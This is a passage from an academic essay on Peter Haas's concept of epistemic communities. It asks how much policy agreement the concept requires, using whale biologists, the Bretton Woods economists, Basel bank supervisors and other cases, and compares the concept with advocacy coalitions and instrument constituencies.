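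This only partly supports Haas. The evidence had undermined one reason for the moratorium but not others. Britain had also made an end to the ban depend on better methods of killing. Spain had filled an earlier quota by illegally taking 77 undersized fin whales, and a new estimate of whale numbers would not reassure anyone who distrusted the whalers for that reason. A person who objects to killing whales on principle has no causal belief for the evidence to undermine. The test can show that such a person is not part of an epistemic community, but not that they are reasoning badly.

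The biologists do not easily qualify as an epistemic community either. If scientists' views on the moratorium depended on their country, new data would probably not have changed many minds. The best evidence that they were still a community is their later work on catch limits. Individual scientists and pairs developed five procedures for setting catches and tested them in simulations, and in 1991 the Scientific Committee recommended one of them, with a minority dissenting.

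One can also object that Haas's distinction favours people with credentials. Haas writes that members' professional pedigrees act as a barrier to entry and limit the influence of outsiders. In whaling, governments could send as many scientists as they liked to the Scientific Committee, so states with fleets helped decide who counted as an expert. Recognised experts could also lack knowledge, as Gulland's remark about 1955 shows. Some people were both experts and campaigners. Holt argued for the moratorium, and the whale biologist Roger Payne, whom Peterson cites, served as scientific adviser to Antigua and Barbuda, which voted for it.

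A defender of Haas could reply that membership depends on how people hold their beliefs, so a campaigner without a degree could qualify. That would be a better rule than the one Haas wrote, but a looser one. The objection is a good reason to change who can be a member, but the environmental coalition would still not be an epistemic community, because its members disagreed about why whaling should stop.

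The coalition has only partly succeeded. Bailey (2008) argues that the norm against commercial whaling never became institutionalized, partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it. Norway has hunted commercially since 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019, according to the campaign group EIA.

### Where the biologists agreed

The biologists of the 1960s shared the broad goal of keeping whale stocks productive, and they agreed on a general policy, limiting the catch from each stock according to its estimated sustainable yield. They took this approach for granted in most of their later quarrels over quotas. The moratorium strained this agreement because some biologists saw a halt as a cautious application of the approach and others saw it as abandoning the approach. Holt's interest in studying undisturbed whales suggests that some biologists had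 also come to want more than a sustainable harvest.

The committee's members agreed less on an instrument. They worked with the 1974 rule for several years before concluding that they could not apply it reliably, and they never agreed on the moratorium as an instrument. They disagreed throughout about settings, because the quota for each stock depended on disputed estimates.

The 1991 procedure came much closer to an agreed instrument and treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. It requires only a record of past catches and estimates of abundance from surveys at sea. It allows no hunting of a stock that has fallen below 54 per cent of its original size, a threshold the commission raised from 50 per cent. If nobody surveys a stock for ten years, the catch limit falls each year by a fifth of the average catch over that decade until it reaches zero or someone surveys the stock again. The commission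 accepted the procedure as the basis for future management but kept the catch limits at zero.

The biologists therefore had most influence when they agreed on a direction, and much less when most of them agreed on a detailed procedure. Unity did not decide the matter. Peterson suggests that ozone scientists and food aid experts, who also disagreed among themselves, kept their influence because other groups challenged them less sharply than environmentalists challenged the whale biologists.

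## Post-war economists and bank supervisors

The whale biologists count as an epistemic community although they never agreed on a moratorium. Two other groups in Haas's collection agreed on far more detailed policies, yet the scholars who studied them distinguished them from epistemic communities. British and American economists prepared the monetary agreement that governments signed at Bretton Woods in 1944. Bank supervisors from the main financial countries wrote the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a minimum capital percentage for international banks.

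Haas calls both groups "epistemic-like" but does not define the term. In a footnote he applies it to earlier studies of experts on fisheries, population policy and development lending. The footnote also lists his own book on the Mediterranean, though he elsewhere treats the ecologists in that case as a full epistemic community. The label alone is therefore little help in identifying what a group lacks, and the reasons for applying it to these two groups have to come from the case studies.

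### What the economists agreed on

In 1941 the British and American governments disagreed sharply about how the world economy should work after the war, as Ikenberry describes in *A World Economy Restored* (1992). The US State Department under Cordell Hull wanted free trade without discrimination between countries. The British cabinet cared more about full employment, and many Conservatives wanted to keep imperial preference, a system of favourable tariffs within the Empire that Hull detested. That summer John Maynard Keynes, an adviser to the British Treasury, went to Washington to negotiate lend-lease, the American wartime aid programme. The draft agreement would have committed Britain to removing its trade preferences. Keynes called an early version "the lunatic proposals of Mr. Hull" and told American officials that countries would need exchange controls after the war.

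By the autumn Keynes was moving towards a different idea, an international institution that would help countries through trade deficits. In December the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked his economist Harry Dexter White to draft a plan for a stabilisation fund. The experts in Ikenberry's account are Keynes, White and the economists around them in the treasuries, other government offices and universities. Many of the Americans also belonged to a study group that the economists Alvin Hansen and Jacob Viner led at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York.

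Their agreement came from how they interpreted recent history. Britain had returned to the gold standard in 1925, which tied the pound to a fixed amount of gold and left the government to correct a trade deficit through falling prices and unemployment. In the 1930s governments tried devaluation, exchange controls and closed trading blocs, and these also did damage. The economists concluded that currencies should be stable and convertible into one another, and that a country should change its exchange rate only under international rules. They also wanted a common fund to lend to countries in temporary difficulty, so that those countries would not have to shrink their economies. More generally, they thought governments should manage the world economy so that open trade was compatible with full employment.

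This was a fairly specific policy direction. It ruled out the gold standard, a closed imperial bloc and Hull's version of free trade. White wrote in 1942 that the belief in leaving trade and payments to balance themselves was a holdover from the nineteenth century and had probably never been sound.

### Two plans for the same problem

A country that imports more than it exports has to pay the difference in money that foreigners will accept, which in the 1940s meant gold or dollars. When its reserves run out, it must cut imports, devalue or let its economy contract. Keynes and White both wanted to lend such a country money while it adjusted, but they disagreed about where the money should come from.

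Keynes proposed a clearing union, a kind of bank for central banks. A country with a deficit would overdraw its account, and the union would credit the surplus country in a new international currency called bancor. White proposed a fund into which members paid gold and their own currencies. A country with a deficit would buy the currency it needed from the fund.

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's stabilisation fund |
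|---|---|---|
| Size | $25 billion to $30 billion | About $5 billion |
| Who creates the money | The union, whenever a member overdraws | Nobody; members pay in existing money |
| What a creditor must provide | Goods in return for bancor, up to the union's limit | No more than its own subscription |

The rule for creditors mattered at least as much as the size. Suppose five countries each have a quota of $5 billion. One exports more than it imports, and the other four import more than they export. If each of the four may overdraw by its quota, the surplus country can end up with $20 billion in bancor in return for goods it has shipped. If each country instead pays $5 billion into a fund, the fund holds $25 billion, but only $5 billion of that is in the surplus country's currency, which the other four all want. Both the surplus country's risk and the credit available to the others are then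 three quarters smaller.

Officials expected the United States to run a surplus after the war and Britain a large deficit, so each expert's preferred instrument suited his own government. Ikenberry attributes the dispute to these circumstances, especially a Congress reluctant to spend, rather than to different professional judgements. He acknowledges that Richard Gardner, the leading historian of the negotiations, saw much more of a clash between national interests.

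The outcome of the dispute is compatible with both views. In September 1943 the British stopped demanding that creditors accept unlimited liability. The British economist Lionel Robbins recalled that they had recognised the demand as politically unacceptable, and that what remained was a compromise between friendly negotiators. They did not concede that Keynes was wrong about the economics. This supports Ikenberry's claim that the experts' professional views were close, but it also means that American politics largely decided which instrument was adopted.

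The final agreement followed White on most points. Members subscribed the capital, which came to $8.8 billion at Bretton Woods, and there was no new currency. Keynes had wanted the union to have the power to tax creditor countries' excess reserves, but the agreement left most of the adjustment to countries with deficits. The British did obtain more freedom to change exchange rates. The negotiators left wartime debts and reconstruction to separate loans and a development bank.

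### How the settlement became possible

Ikenberry thinks power and economic interest explain why the post-war economy was open but not what kind of open economy it was. The United States wanted access to foreign markets, and Britain was too weak to build a closed bloc. A British Foreign Office paper of 1942 doubted that countries such as Canada and Australia would accept one for long. But an open economy could have meant Hull's free trade or something more managed, and the two governments could also have failed to agree, as governments largely had after the First World War.

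The talks moved forward when the subject changed from trade to money. The State Department had led the trade discussions, where imperial preference was an obvious point of dispute. Treasury officials went ahead with monetary planning on their own. Monetary questions were technical, and few politicians could tell which plan would benefit them, so the economists had unusual freedom to negotiate. White told a British official in July 1942 that experts should not need to bargain, because the long-term interests of the major countries were the same. He was less confident about persuading Congress.

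The result appealed to people who disagreed about much else. Keynesian planners saw it as a way to manage the world economy, while free traders saw it as a commitment to expand trade. Ikenberry traces this appeal in magazines of the period, such as the left-wing American *Nation* and the conservative British *Spectator*, and finds that rival proposals disappeared from public debate soon after 1944.

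He also says that the economists' agreement would explain little if political leaders already had a well-developed plan and hired economists to fill in the details, or if they would have reached much the same settlement without them. The evidence on hiring is mixed. Morgenthau distrusted bankers and recruited people who believed in government planning, so he had some idea of the advice he would get. But his department also employed Keynesians, even though he disliked Keynesian ideas about government spending. He seems to have chosen advisers more for their general outlook than to carry out a particular plan.

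### Ikenberry's reasons for the exclusion

Ikenberry writes that the group "did not fully constitute an epistemic community" and gives three reasons: the negotiations created it, its members did not share a scientific theory, and politicians listened to it chiefly because its ideas were useful. He does not mention the disagreement between Keynes and White.

The objection about origins is that Morgenthau and other officials brought the economists into government, and that the economists acquired a common identity only as they planned and negotiated. Haas's four criteria do not require a community to exist before governments need it. He writes that networks of specialists emerge and multiply as demand for their information grows, which describes the Treasury economists fairly well. The objection is more useful as a warning about how much influence to credit to the economists, since a minister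 who picks advisers for their outlook has partly chosen the advice he will receive.

The selection also makes the group look more united than monetary specialists were in general. John Williams, a professor who wanted to extend a currency agreement of 1936, attended early meetings of the Council's study group but soon dropped out. Ikenberry's source, the group's former research secretary, suggested that Williams may have left because he did not share the new thinking. American bankers had their own proposals, tied to gold. If Williams and the bankers count as recognised experts, the experts as a whole did not agree on the direction.

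Ikenberry's point about theory has the firmest basis in Haas's definition, because it concerns causal beliefs. He says the economists' ideas came from a common professional outlook and were not "causal scientific tenets" or a single economic doctrine, so the economists were "at best, a primitive epistemic community". He lists Robbins, for example, among the economists of a Keynesian persuasion, yet Robbins described Keynes's earlier case for national self-sufficiency as "a sad aberration of a noble mind". Haas thought Keynesians could form a community of their own, and the committed Keynesians in this group might have qualified even though the whole group did not.

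Even so, Ikenberry may be asking for more than Haas does. Haas says that causal beliefs need not rest on the methods of natural science and can come from a profession's shared knowledge of social processes. The economists shared such beliefs, namely that the gold standard turned trade deficits into unemployment and that competitive devaluation did not solve the problem. But they had learned this mainly from failed policies, and economists with different theories of depressions could accept it. Whether that is enough depends on how much theory a "causal belief" requires, which Haas leaves almost as open as how specific the policy enterprise must be.

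The remaining reason is that, according to Ikenberry, the economists' ideas prevailed mainly because politicians could build coalitions around them, though he accepts that their technical knowledge gave them an advantage in framing the issues. This limits what their expertise can explain, but it does not affect whether they were a community, since Haas expects some leaders to consult experts for political reasons and thinks such experts may still get their own views adopted.

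In Haas's account, politics held the specialists back, and he concludes that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". Ikenberry is more favourable to them, arguing that the war and American power also gave the economists room to act, because governments had to make new rules and were unhappy with the old ones.

If Ikenberry had thought that an epistemic community must agree on an instrument, he could have given the clash between the two plans as an obvious fourth reason. He describes both plans in detail and still concludes that the economists shared a core set of beliefs on the basic issues. An argument from omission is never strong, but the dates support this one. By the Bretton Woods conference, the economists had agreed on a fund, its size and the obligations of its creditors, and this did not change his judgement.

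### What the Basel ratio requires

The bank supervisors belonged to a committee that central banks set up in 1974 and that met in Basel, Switzerland. Its members were senior officials from 12 countries with very different systems of supervision. They had authority over banks at home but could only recommend common rules.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay, the shareholders lose first, so depositors are safe as long as the losses are smaller than the capital. The Basel Accord required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset for risk. The weight was zero for loans to the governments of industrial countries and 100 per cent for loans to companies.

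| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 540 |

The bank needs capital of 8 per cent of $540 million, or $43.2 million. If it has only $40 million, its ratio is 7.4 per cent and it breaks the rule. It can raise another $3.2 million from shareholders. Or it can sell $40 million of its company loans and buy government bonds, which reduces the weighted total to $500 million and brings the ratio to 8 per cent.

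No theory of banking shows that 8 per cent is better than 7 or 9. The right figure depends on how large a loss one expects and how much one minds making loans more expensive. Supervisors who agreed on 8 per cent still disagreed somewhat about what should count as capital. Up to half of the required capital could consist of items other than shareholders' funds and published reserves, and national supervisors had some choice over which items to allow. Japanese banks, for example, could count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on shares, which were large at the time because Japanese share prices had risen so far.

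### Competition between banks

Capital is costly for a bank because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Suppose shareholders want 15 per cent a year and depositors 7 per cent. A bank that finances a $100 million loan with $8 million of capital and $92 million of deposits pays $7.64 million a year for the money. A competitor with only $3 million of capital pays $7.24 million, so it can charge the borrower 0.4 percentage points less and earn the same profit. The gap would be smaller if shareholders accepted a lower return from the safer bank.

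A supervisor who makes banks safer may therefore cause them to lose business to banks in countries with looser rules. Ethan Kapstein, an American political scientist, called this the "regulator's dilemma" in the title of a 1989 article. A common standard solves it but favours banks that already hold enough capital, because their competitors must raise more and lose a cost advantage. A supervisor in a country whose banks hold little capital has a reason to oppose the standard, even if he believes that more capital would make them safer.

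This separates the supervisors from the kind of group Haas had in mind. He expects members' shared beliefs to outweigh pressure to give the advice their political superiors would prefer. The supervisors did worry about the health of the banking system, but each was also responsible for banks that competed with the others'.

### American and British power

*Between Power and Purpose* (Kapstein 1992) begins with the debt crisis of the early 1980s, when developing countries could not repay their large debts to commercial banks. Central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could become a global catastrophe and force governments to intervene on a massive scale. They thus shared a goal and at least one important causal belief, but Kapstein writes that they "did not initially agree on a policy project" for strengthening the international payments system. His notes mention several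 candidates, including an international deposit insurance corporation, reserves against bad loans, and capital standards.

The United States took the lead. In 1983 Congress instructed officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital, and the Federal Reserve proposed a risk-adjusted measure for American banks in January 1986. A year later the American and British authorities announced a common standard. The Basel committee took up the negotiations in earnest only after Japan had joined the talks, and it published proposals in December 1987.

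London and New York were the leading centres of international banking, so foreign banks wanting to do business there had to expect the Anglo-American rule to apply to them. Kapstein's notes cite an August 1987 report in the *American Banker* of record share issues by Japanese banks. Japanese banks may have been preparing for the rule months before the committee proposed one, although the booming stock market also made it a good time to sell shares.

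Kapstein argues that the supervisors agreed on a uniform standard partly because the United States and Britain were powerful and partly because the two countries wanted the same thing. He doesn't argue that the central bankers were an epistemic community, so Haas groups them with the economists. The interviews Kapstein cites were with Federal Reserve and Bank of England officials, who had reason to remember their own institutions as decisive. But *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), a later study of how financial rules converge across countries, also treats the two countries as central. It describes them as the dominant players in capital markets and includes political and market pressure among the mechanisms of convergence.

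The use of power cannot be what disqualifies the supervisors, because Haas counts the ozone scientists as an epistemic community even though the United States pressed other governments to control CFCs. Adler and Haas (1992) also suggest in the collection's conclusion, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, that international cooperation may depend on states using their power on behalf of practices that epistemic communities helped to create. In Haas's account of CFCs, however, experts formed a view that a powerful government then adopted, whereas in Kapstein's account two governments used their position to produce the agreement among the supervisors themselves.

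### The two groups compared

Neither group agreed on policy at every level of detail at the start, but both did by the time their agreements were final.

| Level | Economists, 1942 | Economists, 1944 | Supervisors, early 1980s | Supervisors, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid a repeat of the interwar slump | Same | Prevent a collapse of international banking | Same |
| Direction | Open but managed world economy | Same | None agreed | Common minimum rules for bank safety |
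| Instrument | Disputed: union or fund | Fund | None agreed | Ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets |
| Setting | Disputed | $8.8 billion | None agreed | 8 per cent |

Agreeing on a number did not make the supervisors an epistemic community. If experts had only to agree on a policy setting, the supervisors of 1988 would qualify more readily than the arms controllers or the whale biologists. But Kapstein explains the uniform standard partly by power, and an agreement reached under pressure from two members is poor evidence of what the others believed.

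The supervisors' early disagreement does seem to count against calling them an epistemic community. Kapstein contrasts it with their shared belief about bank runs. His term, "policy project", is close to Adler's wording of the fourth criterion, which suggests that for Kapstein a shared goal and a shared fear did not amount to a project. At first the supervisors probably lacked a direction as well as an instrument, because insuring depositors, which limits the damage when a bank fails, is a different approach from requiring more capital, which makes failure less likely. Someone who described both as ways to strengthen banking could reply that the supervisors had a direction all along and lacked only an instrument.

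The economists agreed on a policy direction early on but disagreed about the instrument for about two years. Ikenberry's reservations concern the group's origins, the depth of its theory and the reasons for its influence. Ikenberry and Kapstein, writing in the same collection, therefore excluded their groups on different grounds, and only Kapstein's mention of a missing policy project bears on the fourth criterion.

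The verdict on the supervisors is also disputable. In the abstract of a talk on the Basel accords, Zielinski treats central bankers as an epistemic community and asks how regular meetings in Basel help them to develop "a common set of normative beliefs". Officials who have met for years and must apply the same rule may well come to think alike. If so, governments formed this community by making its members negotiate, which is the same objection Ikenberry raised about the economists.

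## How much agreement the historical cases show

The table below covers the six groups described so far and two more from Haas's 1992 collection, specialists on trade in services and reformers of food aid. Early agreement is the most specific level at which members agreed when their advice began to influence policy. Later agreement is the most specific level they reached.

| Group | Early agreement | Later agreement | Main dispute | Classed as a community |
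|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean ecologists | Direction, 1970s | Direction | Which pollutants and sources to cover, mainly among governments | Yes |
| Nuclear arms controllers | Direction, 1961 | Instrument, for most members, 1969 | Missile defence | Yes |
| Ozone scientists | Direction, 1986 | Instrument, 1988 | Whether to act before anyone had measured damage | Yes |
| Whale biologists | Direction, 1960s | Instrument, for most members, 1991 | Quotas and the moratorium | Yes |
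| Services specialists | Instrument, 1980s | Instrument | The detailed rules | Yes |
| Food aid reformers | Direction | Instrument | Economic policy, with rival groups of experts | Yes |
| Post-war economists | Direction, 1942 | Setting, 1944 | A clearing union or a fund | No |
| Bank supervisors | Goal, early 1980s | Setting, 1988 | How to make banks safer | No |

### Trade in services and food aid

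Governments used to regulate banking, insurance and telecommunications nationally or run them as public monopolies, and they thought it risky to open them to foreign firms. Drake and Nicolaïdis (1992), in *Ideas, interests, and institutionalization*, argued that a community of specialists changed this by persuading officials to see such services as trade. On this view, an insurer that covers a foreign ship is an exporter, like a car maker that sells abroad. Governments put services on the agenda of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed trade in goods.

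Choosing the GATT as the forum settled much of the policy. Adler and Haas (2009), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, a Spanish translation of their conclusion to the 1992 collection, point out that the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development could have taken up the subject instead, and they think it would have produced regulation rather than open markets. As the talks turned to details, the specialists took less part, but the framework they had proposed survived. Experts from Europe and developing countries brought more varied ideas into the community as they joined.

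If opening markets by negotiation is a policy direction, then an agreement under the GATT is an instrument, and the services specialists agreed on something more specific at the outset than any other accepted group did. Someone who sees the GATT only as a place to negotiate would say that they agreed only on a direction. The group was also more mixed than those in the other cases. According to Cross, it included journalists, officials, lawyers, academics and industry specialists, which makes expertise hard to separate from commercial interest.

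Food aid began partly as a way for rich countries to dispose of surplus grain. Hopkins (1992), in *Reform in the international food aid regime*, links later reforms to a community of economists and aid administrators who wanted the aid to serve development in the countries that received it. They drew up new criteria for allocating and transferring food aid. Adler and Haas add that the community accepted American farmers' need for export income as a political fact, and so did not ask whether food aid should exist. Hopkins thinks domestic politics may have increased the amount of aid.

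The reformers' agreement on a policy direction was significant because it did not follow from their causal beliefs alone. An economist could share their view of how free grain affects farmers in a poor country and still conclude that donors should send money instead. Adler and Haas report that the reformers had to promote their preferred economic policies in competition with other epistemic communities and under strong pressure from the World Bank.

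### The readings against the eight groups

Each reading of Haas's criterion sorts the eight groups differently, and the result depends on whether one looks at early or later agreement.

| Reading | Early: accepted groups it excludes | Early: rejected groups it admits | Later: accepted groups it excludes | Later: rejected groups it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | None | Both | None | Both |
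| Goal | None | Both | None | Both |
| Direction | None | Economists | None | Both |
| Instrument | All but the services specialists | Neither | Mediterranean ecologists | Both |
| Setting | All | Neither | All | Both |

The direction reading does best on early agreement, classifying seven of the eight groups as the case studies do. The practice and goal readings match them on six groups and the instrument reading on three. On later agreement, the setting reading gets all eight wrong, because the only two groups that agreed on numbers are the two Haas called "epistemic-like".

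The direction reading does better than the goal reading only because it excludes the bank supervisors. But the supervisors may also have failed the criterion of shared principled beliefs, since each was responsible for banks that competed with the others' banks. If they did, a researcher who used the goal reading together with Haas's other three criteria would exclude them too.

The classifications are also less firm than the table implies. Cross describes the post-war economists as an influential epistemic community and mentions central bankers as another. Dunlop also treats the economists as one, which officials assembled to help them move away from unregulated free trade. Even Adler and Haas call the economists an incipient community. If both rejected groups count, the practice and goal readings classify all eight groups correctly. The instrument reading classifies seven correctly when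 judged by later agreement, leaving out only the ecologists.

The timing of influence is a problem for the instrument reading, though that last result may give it some support. The arms controllers and the whale biologists both had influence years before most of their members agreed on an instrument. On this reading, neither group was an epistemic community when it had the influence that the theory is supposed to explain.

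### Adler and Haas on consensus

In their conclusion, the editors, Adler and Haas, write that a community which loses its consensus also loses authority, and that decision makers then pay less attention to its advice. Their main example is whaling. Better models for estimating sustainable catches sharpened tensions among the biologists, who split into competing interest groups and smaller epistemic communities. The editors also mention the World Bank, which moved from building infrastructure to reducing poverty and then to promoting exports as new groups of experts became involved.

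They also suggest that communities with simple, integrative ideas may succeed more often than others, because politicians can use such ideas to build larger coalitions. A detailed programme gives more people something to object to. They see arms control as a compromise between those who wanted general disarmament and those who wanted military superiority, and Bretton Woods as a compromise between free trade and protection.

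The two claims are compatible if members need to agree firmly on a few general points. But the whale biologists mostly agreed that catches should depend on the estimated yield of each stock, and their disputes over the estimates and the moratorium still weakened them. So disagreement about instruments and settings can reduce experts' influence, even if it does not stop them from being a community. How much influence they lose probably depends on whether governments are asking for a general approach or a number. The whaling commission needed a number for each stock every year, while Kennedy's government in 1961 needed a way of thinking about nuclear weapons.

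Adler and Haas divide the Bretton Woods agreement in a similar way. The experts' consensus produced its core, which included fixed exchange rates, convertible currencies and no devaluation without consultation. Political power determined how much support countries in deficit would receive and how far creditors would share the burden. This fits the view that experts agree on a direction and governments decide the rest.

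Elsewhere they claim more for the experts. They write that the arms controllers supplied essential details of the ABM Treaty and that the ozone scientists identified the levels at which emissions should be held. They even say communities have tended to provide the details of regulations rather than define a policy area more broadly. If so, agreement on instruments and settings would be more central to what communities do. However, they describe the services specialists, who are an exception, as withdrawing when the details came up. Negotiators, rather than the experts, also settled the size of the 1987 cut in CFCs and the number of sites in the ABM Treaty.

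### Cohesion, beliefs and bargaining

Cross asks how closely members are bound together rather than what they agree on. She measures cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, their professional norms, and their common culture. A community need not be strong on all four. She gives the example of ambassadors to the European Union, who receive instructions from their capitals but tend to persuade their governments of the benefits of common action. When senior EU military officers have instructions that would break an existing consensus, they sometimes stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

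None of Cross's four measures of cohesion concerns policy. The bank supervisors would score well on them, since they were senior officials with similar jobs who had met in Basel since 1974, yet in the early 1980s they had not agreed on a policy direction. The arms controllers had agreed on one, but they would score lower on training because physicists and economists approached the subject very differently. Cohesion may help members reach agreement, as Cross suggests, but a researcher cannot infer how much they agree from how cohesive they are.

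Cross also rewords Haas's criteria to cover experts who are not scientists. Members "share professional judgment on a policy issue", weigh the validity of their policy goals, follow common practices and share principled beliefs. The requirement of shared judgement could be more demanding than anything in Haas's definition. In 1961 the arms controllers shared a judgement on how to prevent nuclear war but not on missile defence, so whether they meet it depends on how broad "a policy issue" can be, which Cross's wording doesn't settle any more than Haas's does.

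Dunlop gives most weight to causal beliefs and notions of validity. She finds that few studies apply all four criteria, which suggests that many researchers do without a test of the policy enterprise. She also classifies values, causal beliefs and notions of validity as the substantive means that experts offer officials, and the policy enterprise as the end to which they direct that knowledge. This comes closest to the goal reading. However, she designed the scheme to describe what officials learn from experts, and it seems odd to classify values as means when they give members a reason to act.

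The history of cholera supports her emphasis on causes. Cross cites Youde's account of how scientists disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. They reached a consensus only in the late 1890s, which allowed governments to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. Both camps had presumably wanted to stop cholera all along, and only their beliefs about its cause changed.

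People can agree on causes without favouring any policy. Adler and Haas describe negotiations over deep seabed mining, where a consensus on its economics increased the number of possible agreements and helped negotiators find compromises. An economist who wanted private companies to mine the seabed and one who wanted an international authority to do it could both rely on the same estimates of costs and revenues. The practice reading, unlike the direction reading, allows the two to count as members of one epistemic community, which would make the word "policy" in Haas's fourth criterion redundant.

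James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, treated epistemic communities as participants in bargaining in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, his commentary in the 1992 collection. As Dunlop summarises him, a community starts as a "natural coalition" of people who share its beliefs and gains influence by turning this into a "winning coalition" that can carry its policy enterprise forward. To do that, it has to offer something to people who do not share its beliefs. The Mediterranean ecologists' broad programme did this, since governments that cared little about ecology could still want the laboratories and training.

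Sebenius's account suggests both a lower and an upper limit on useful agreement. Members who want to bargain together must be able to tell whether a proposed deal is better than no deal, and a shared goal may not be enough for this. In 1987, two scientists who both wanted to protect the ozone layer would have judged the Montreal Protocol differently if one wanted to cut emissions early and the other wanted to wait for firmer evidence. But members who insist on one instrument have little to trade. Keynes and his colleagues gave up the clearing union and accepted a smaller fund because it still served the general approach both sides agreed on. Sebenius's argument is about what makes a community effective, so it supports the direction reading only indirectly.

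### Advocacy coalitions and instrument constituencies

Students of public policy have faced the same problem with other groups. The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith from the late 1980s, explains policy by competition between coalitions of officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups, and sorts their beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field of policy, and include how serious its problems are and what general strategy to follow. Secondary beliefs concern the details of rules, budgets and programmes.

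Coalitions form around policy core beliefs. Members are expected to disagree more about secondary beliefs and to give these up first when the evidence goes against them. In the invented group that studies antibiotic resistance, using fewer drugs would belong to the policy core, and the starting date of a ban would be secondary. The ozone scientists changed their instruments but kept their aim, much as the framework predicts.

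Sabatier's framework does not match the four levels exactly. Sabatier counted a preference for one broad type of instrument, such as regulation rather than payments, as part of the policy core. In later versions of the framework, the core can also include a preference on a particular measure if that measure has long divided the field. Preferences on missile defence and the whaling moratorium would both qualify. On that view, Brennan's support for large defences put him at odds with the other arms controllers over more than means, and he and they belonged to different coalitions by 1969.

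Experts in an epistemic community already have to share causal beliefs and standards of evidence, which is a demanding requirement. Arguably, they need not agree on more policy than members of an advocacy coalition do, even though coalitions include lobbyists and journalists. Dunlop warns that when studies treat epistemic communities as parts of advocacy coalitions, coalition theory provides most of the explanation. The layers are useful here only as evidence from a neighbouring theory that agreement on a general strategy is enough to hold a group together.

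Another line of research assigns agreement on an instrument to a different kind of group, the instrument constituency. Voß and Simons (2014), in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation*, found that a network of people from universities, consultancies, business, government and campaign groups had formed around emissions trading itself, in which governments cap total pollution and let firms buy and sell permits. Such people may want different things from the instrument. An economist may want to show that markets can control pollution, a broker to have a new market to work in, and an official to have a policy that industry will tolerate. A constituency may also promote its instrument for other problems, which a group defined by its concern for one problem would have less reason to do.

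In *Who is a stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue that epistemic communities define problems, instrument constituencies develop solutions and advocacy coalitions fight to get those solutions adopted. If they are right, requiring an epistemic community to agree on an instrument confuses it with an instrument constituency. Anthony Zito, who had earlier studied epistemic communities in European acid rain policy, has also compared epistemic communities with instrument constituencies.

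Supporters of the whaling moratorium agreed on a catch limit of zero for reasons that ranged from bad data to cruelty, so they look much more like an instrument constituency than an epistemic community. The distinction is useful here, but the two kinds of group can do some of the same work. Haas lists proposing specific policies among the things epistemic communities do, and the food aid reformers both defined a problem and drew up the criteria meant to solve it. One person can also belong to both kinds of group. This research therefore shows that agreement on an instrument is not enough to make a group an epistemic community, but not that an epistemic community must lack such agreement.

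### The case for requiring an instrument

A strict reading of the shared policy enterprise would guard against the loose usage Dunlop found, in which "epistemic community" means any experts who give advice. Almost any committee of specialists works on common problems and hopes to improve human welfare, so on the practice reading, and perhaps the goal reading, this criterion would rarely exclude a group that met the others. Including it in the definition would then be pointless.

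A more serious argument for requiring specific agreement is that vague agreement makes a community's influence hard to test. Adler and Haas claim that anyone who knows which epistemic community has prevailed can work out the likely policies. This is possible only if the community's preferences are specific. In 1985 a group that agreed only on protecting the ozone layer might have supported an aerosol ban, a cap on production capacity, cuts in all uses of CFCs, or more research before any controls. A researcher could have credited the scientists whichever of these policies governments chose. If the group had agreed on cuts in all uses, a treaty that dealt only with spray cans would have been evidence against its influence.

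A shared policy direction can also yield predictions that might fail. The ecologists' approach implied a plan covering many pollutants from land and sea, so a treaty limited to tankers would have shown that they had lost. A researcher needs to know only which outcomes the community's preferences rule out. Haas advises researchers to ask, among other things, which alternatives the community's influence closed off.

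Agreement on an instrument can even make influence harder to trace, because experts often reach it while working with governments. The economists settled on a fund during two years of official negotiations, and the supervisors settled on a capital ratio after the American and British authorities had announced one. By then the experts and the governments agreed, so an observer could not easily tell who had persuaded whom. A general approach is more likely to predate official involvement, as Wohlstetter's and Schelling's work on vulnerable weapons did, and publication dates can show this.

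Those who require experts to agree on a specific instrument are still right that a shared direction is easier to broaden after the event. A researcher can, for instance, describe deposit insurance and capital rules as two ways of making banks safer. Instruments can be broadened too, since scheduled cuts in CFCs can be described so that a complete ban counts as one of them. The remedy in both cases is to write down what the experts agreed on before looking at the policy that governments adopted.

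### Failed and rival communities

All six accepted groups agreed at least on a direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a community must do so, because researchers found most of these groups by looking at policies that experts had helped to produce. Suppose there are 100 groups of experts who share values, causal beliefs and standards of evidence, and that 20 agree on a direction and 80 only on a goal. If 10 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 influence policy, then 10 of the 14 successful groups agree on a direction. Someone who studied only those 14 would conclude that such agreement is typical of epistemic communities, although 80 of the 100 groups lack it. Agreement on a direction might help a group influence policy without being part of what makes it a community.

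The people who developed the theory also did much of the coding. Haas wrote the studies of the Mediterranean and ozone, Adler wrote the one on arms control, and together they wrote the conclusion comparing the cases. They say the contributors took care to identify each community's beliefs separately from its actions and before it became involved in policy. This method is right but hard to apply to groups whose views developed in office, as the arms controllers' view of missile defence did.

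Some of the editors' judgements seem generous. They say the whale biologists' ideas had a lasting effect that helped produce a moratorium on hunting certain species. If they mean the 1982 moratorium, the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended it. They also note that most of the communities had fewer than 35 members. Groups that small are easier to study, but researchers can also more easily make them unanimous by choosing whom to include.

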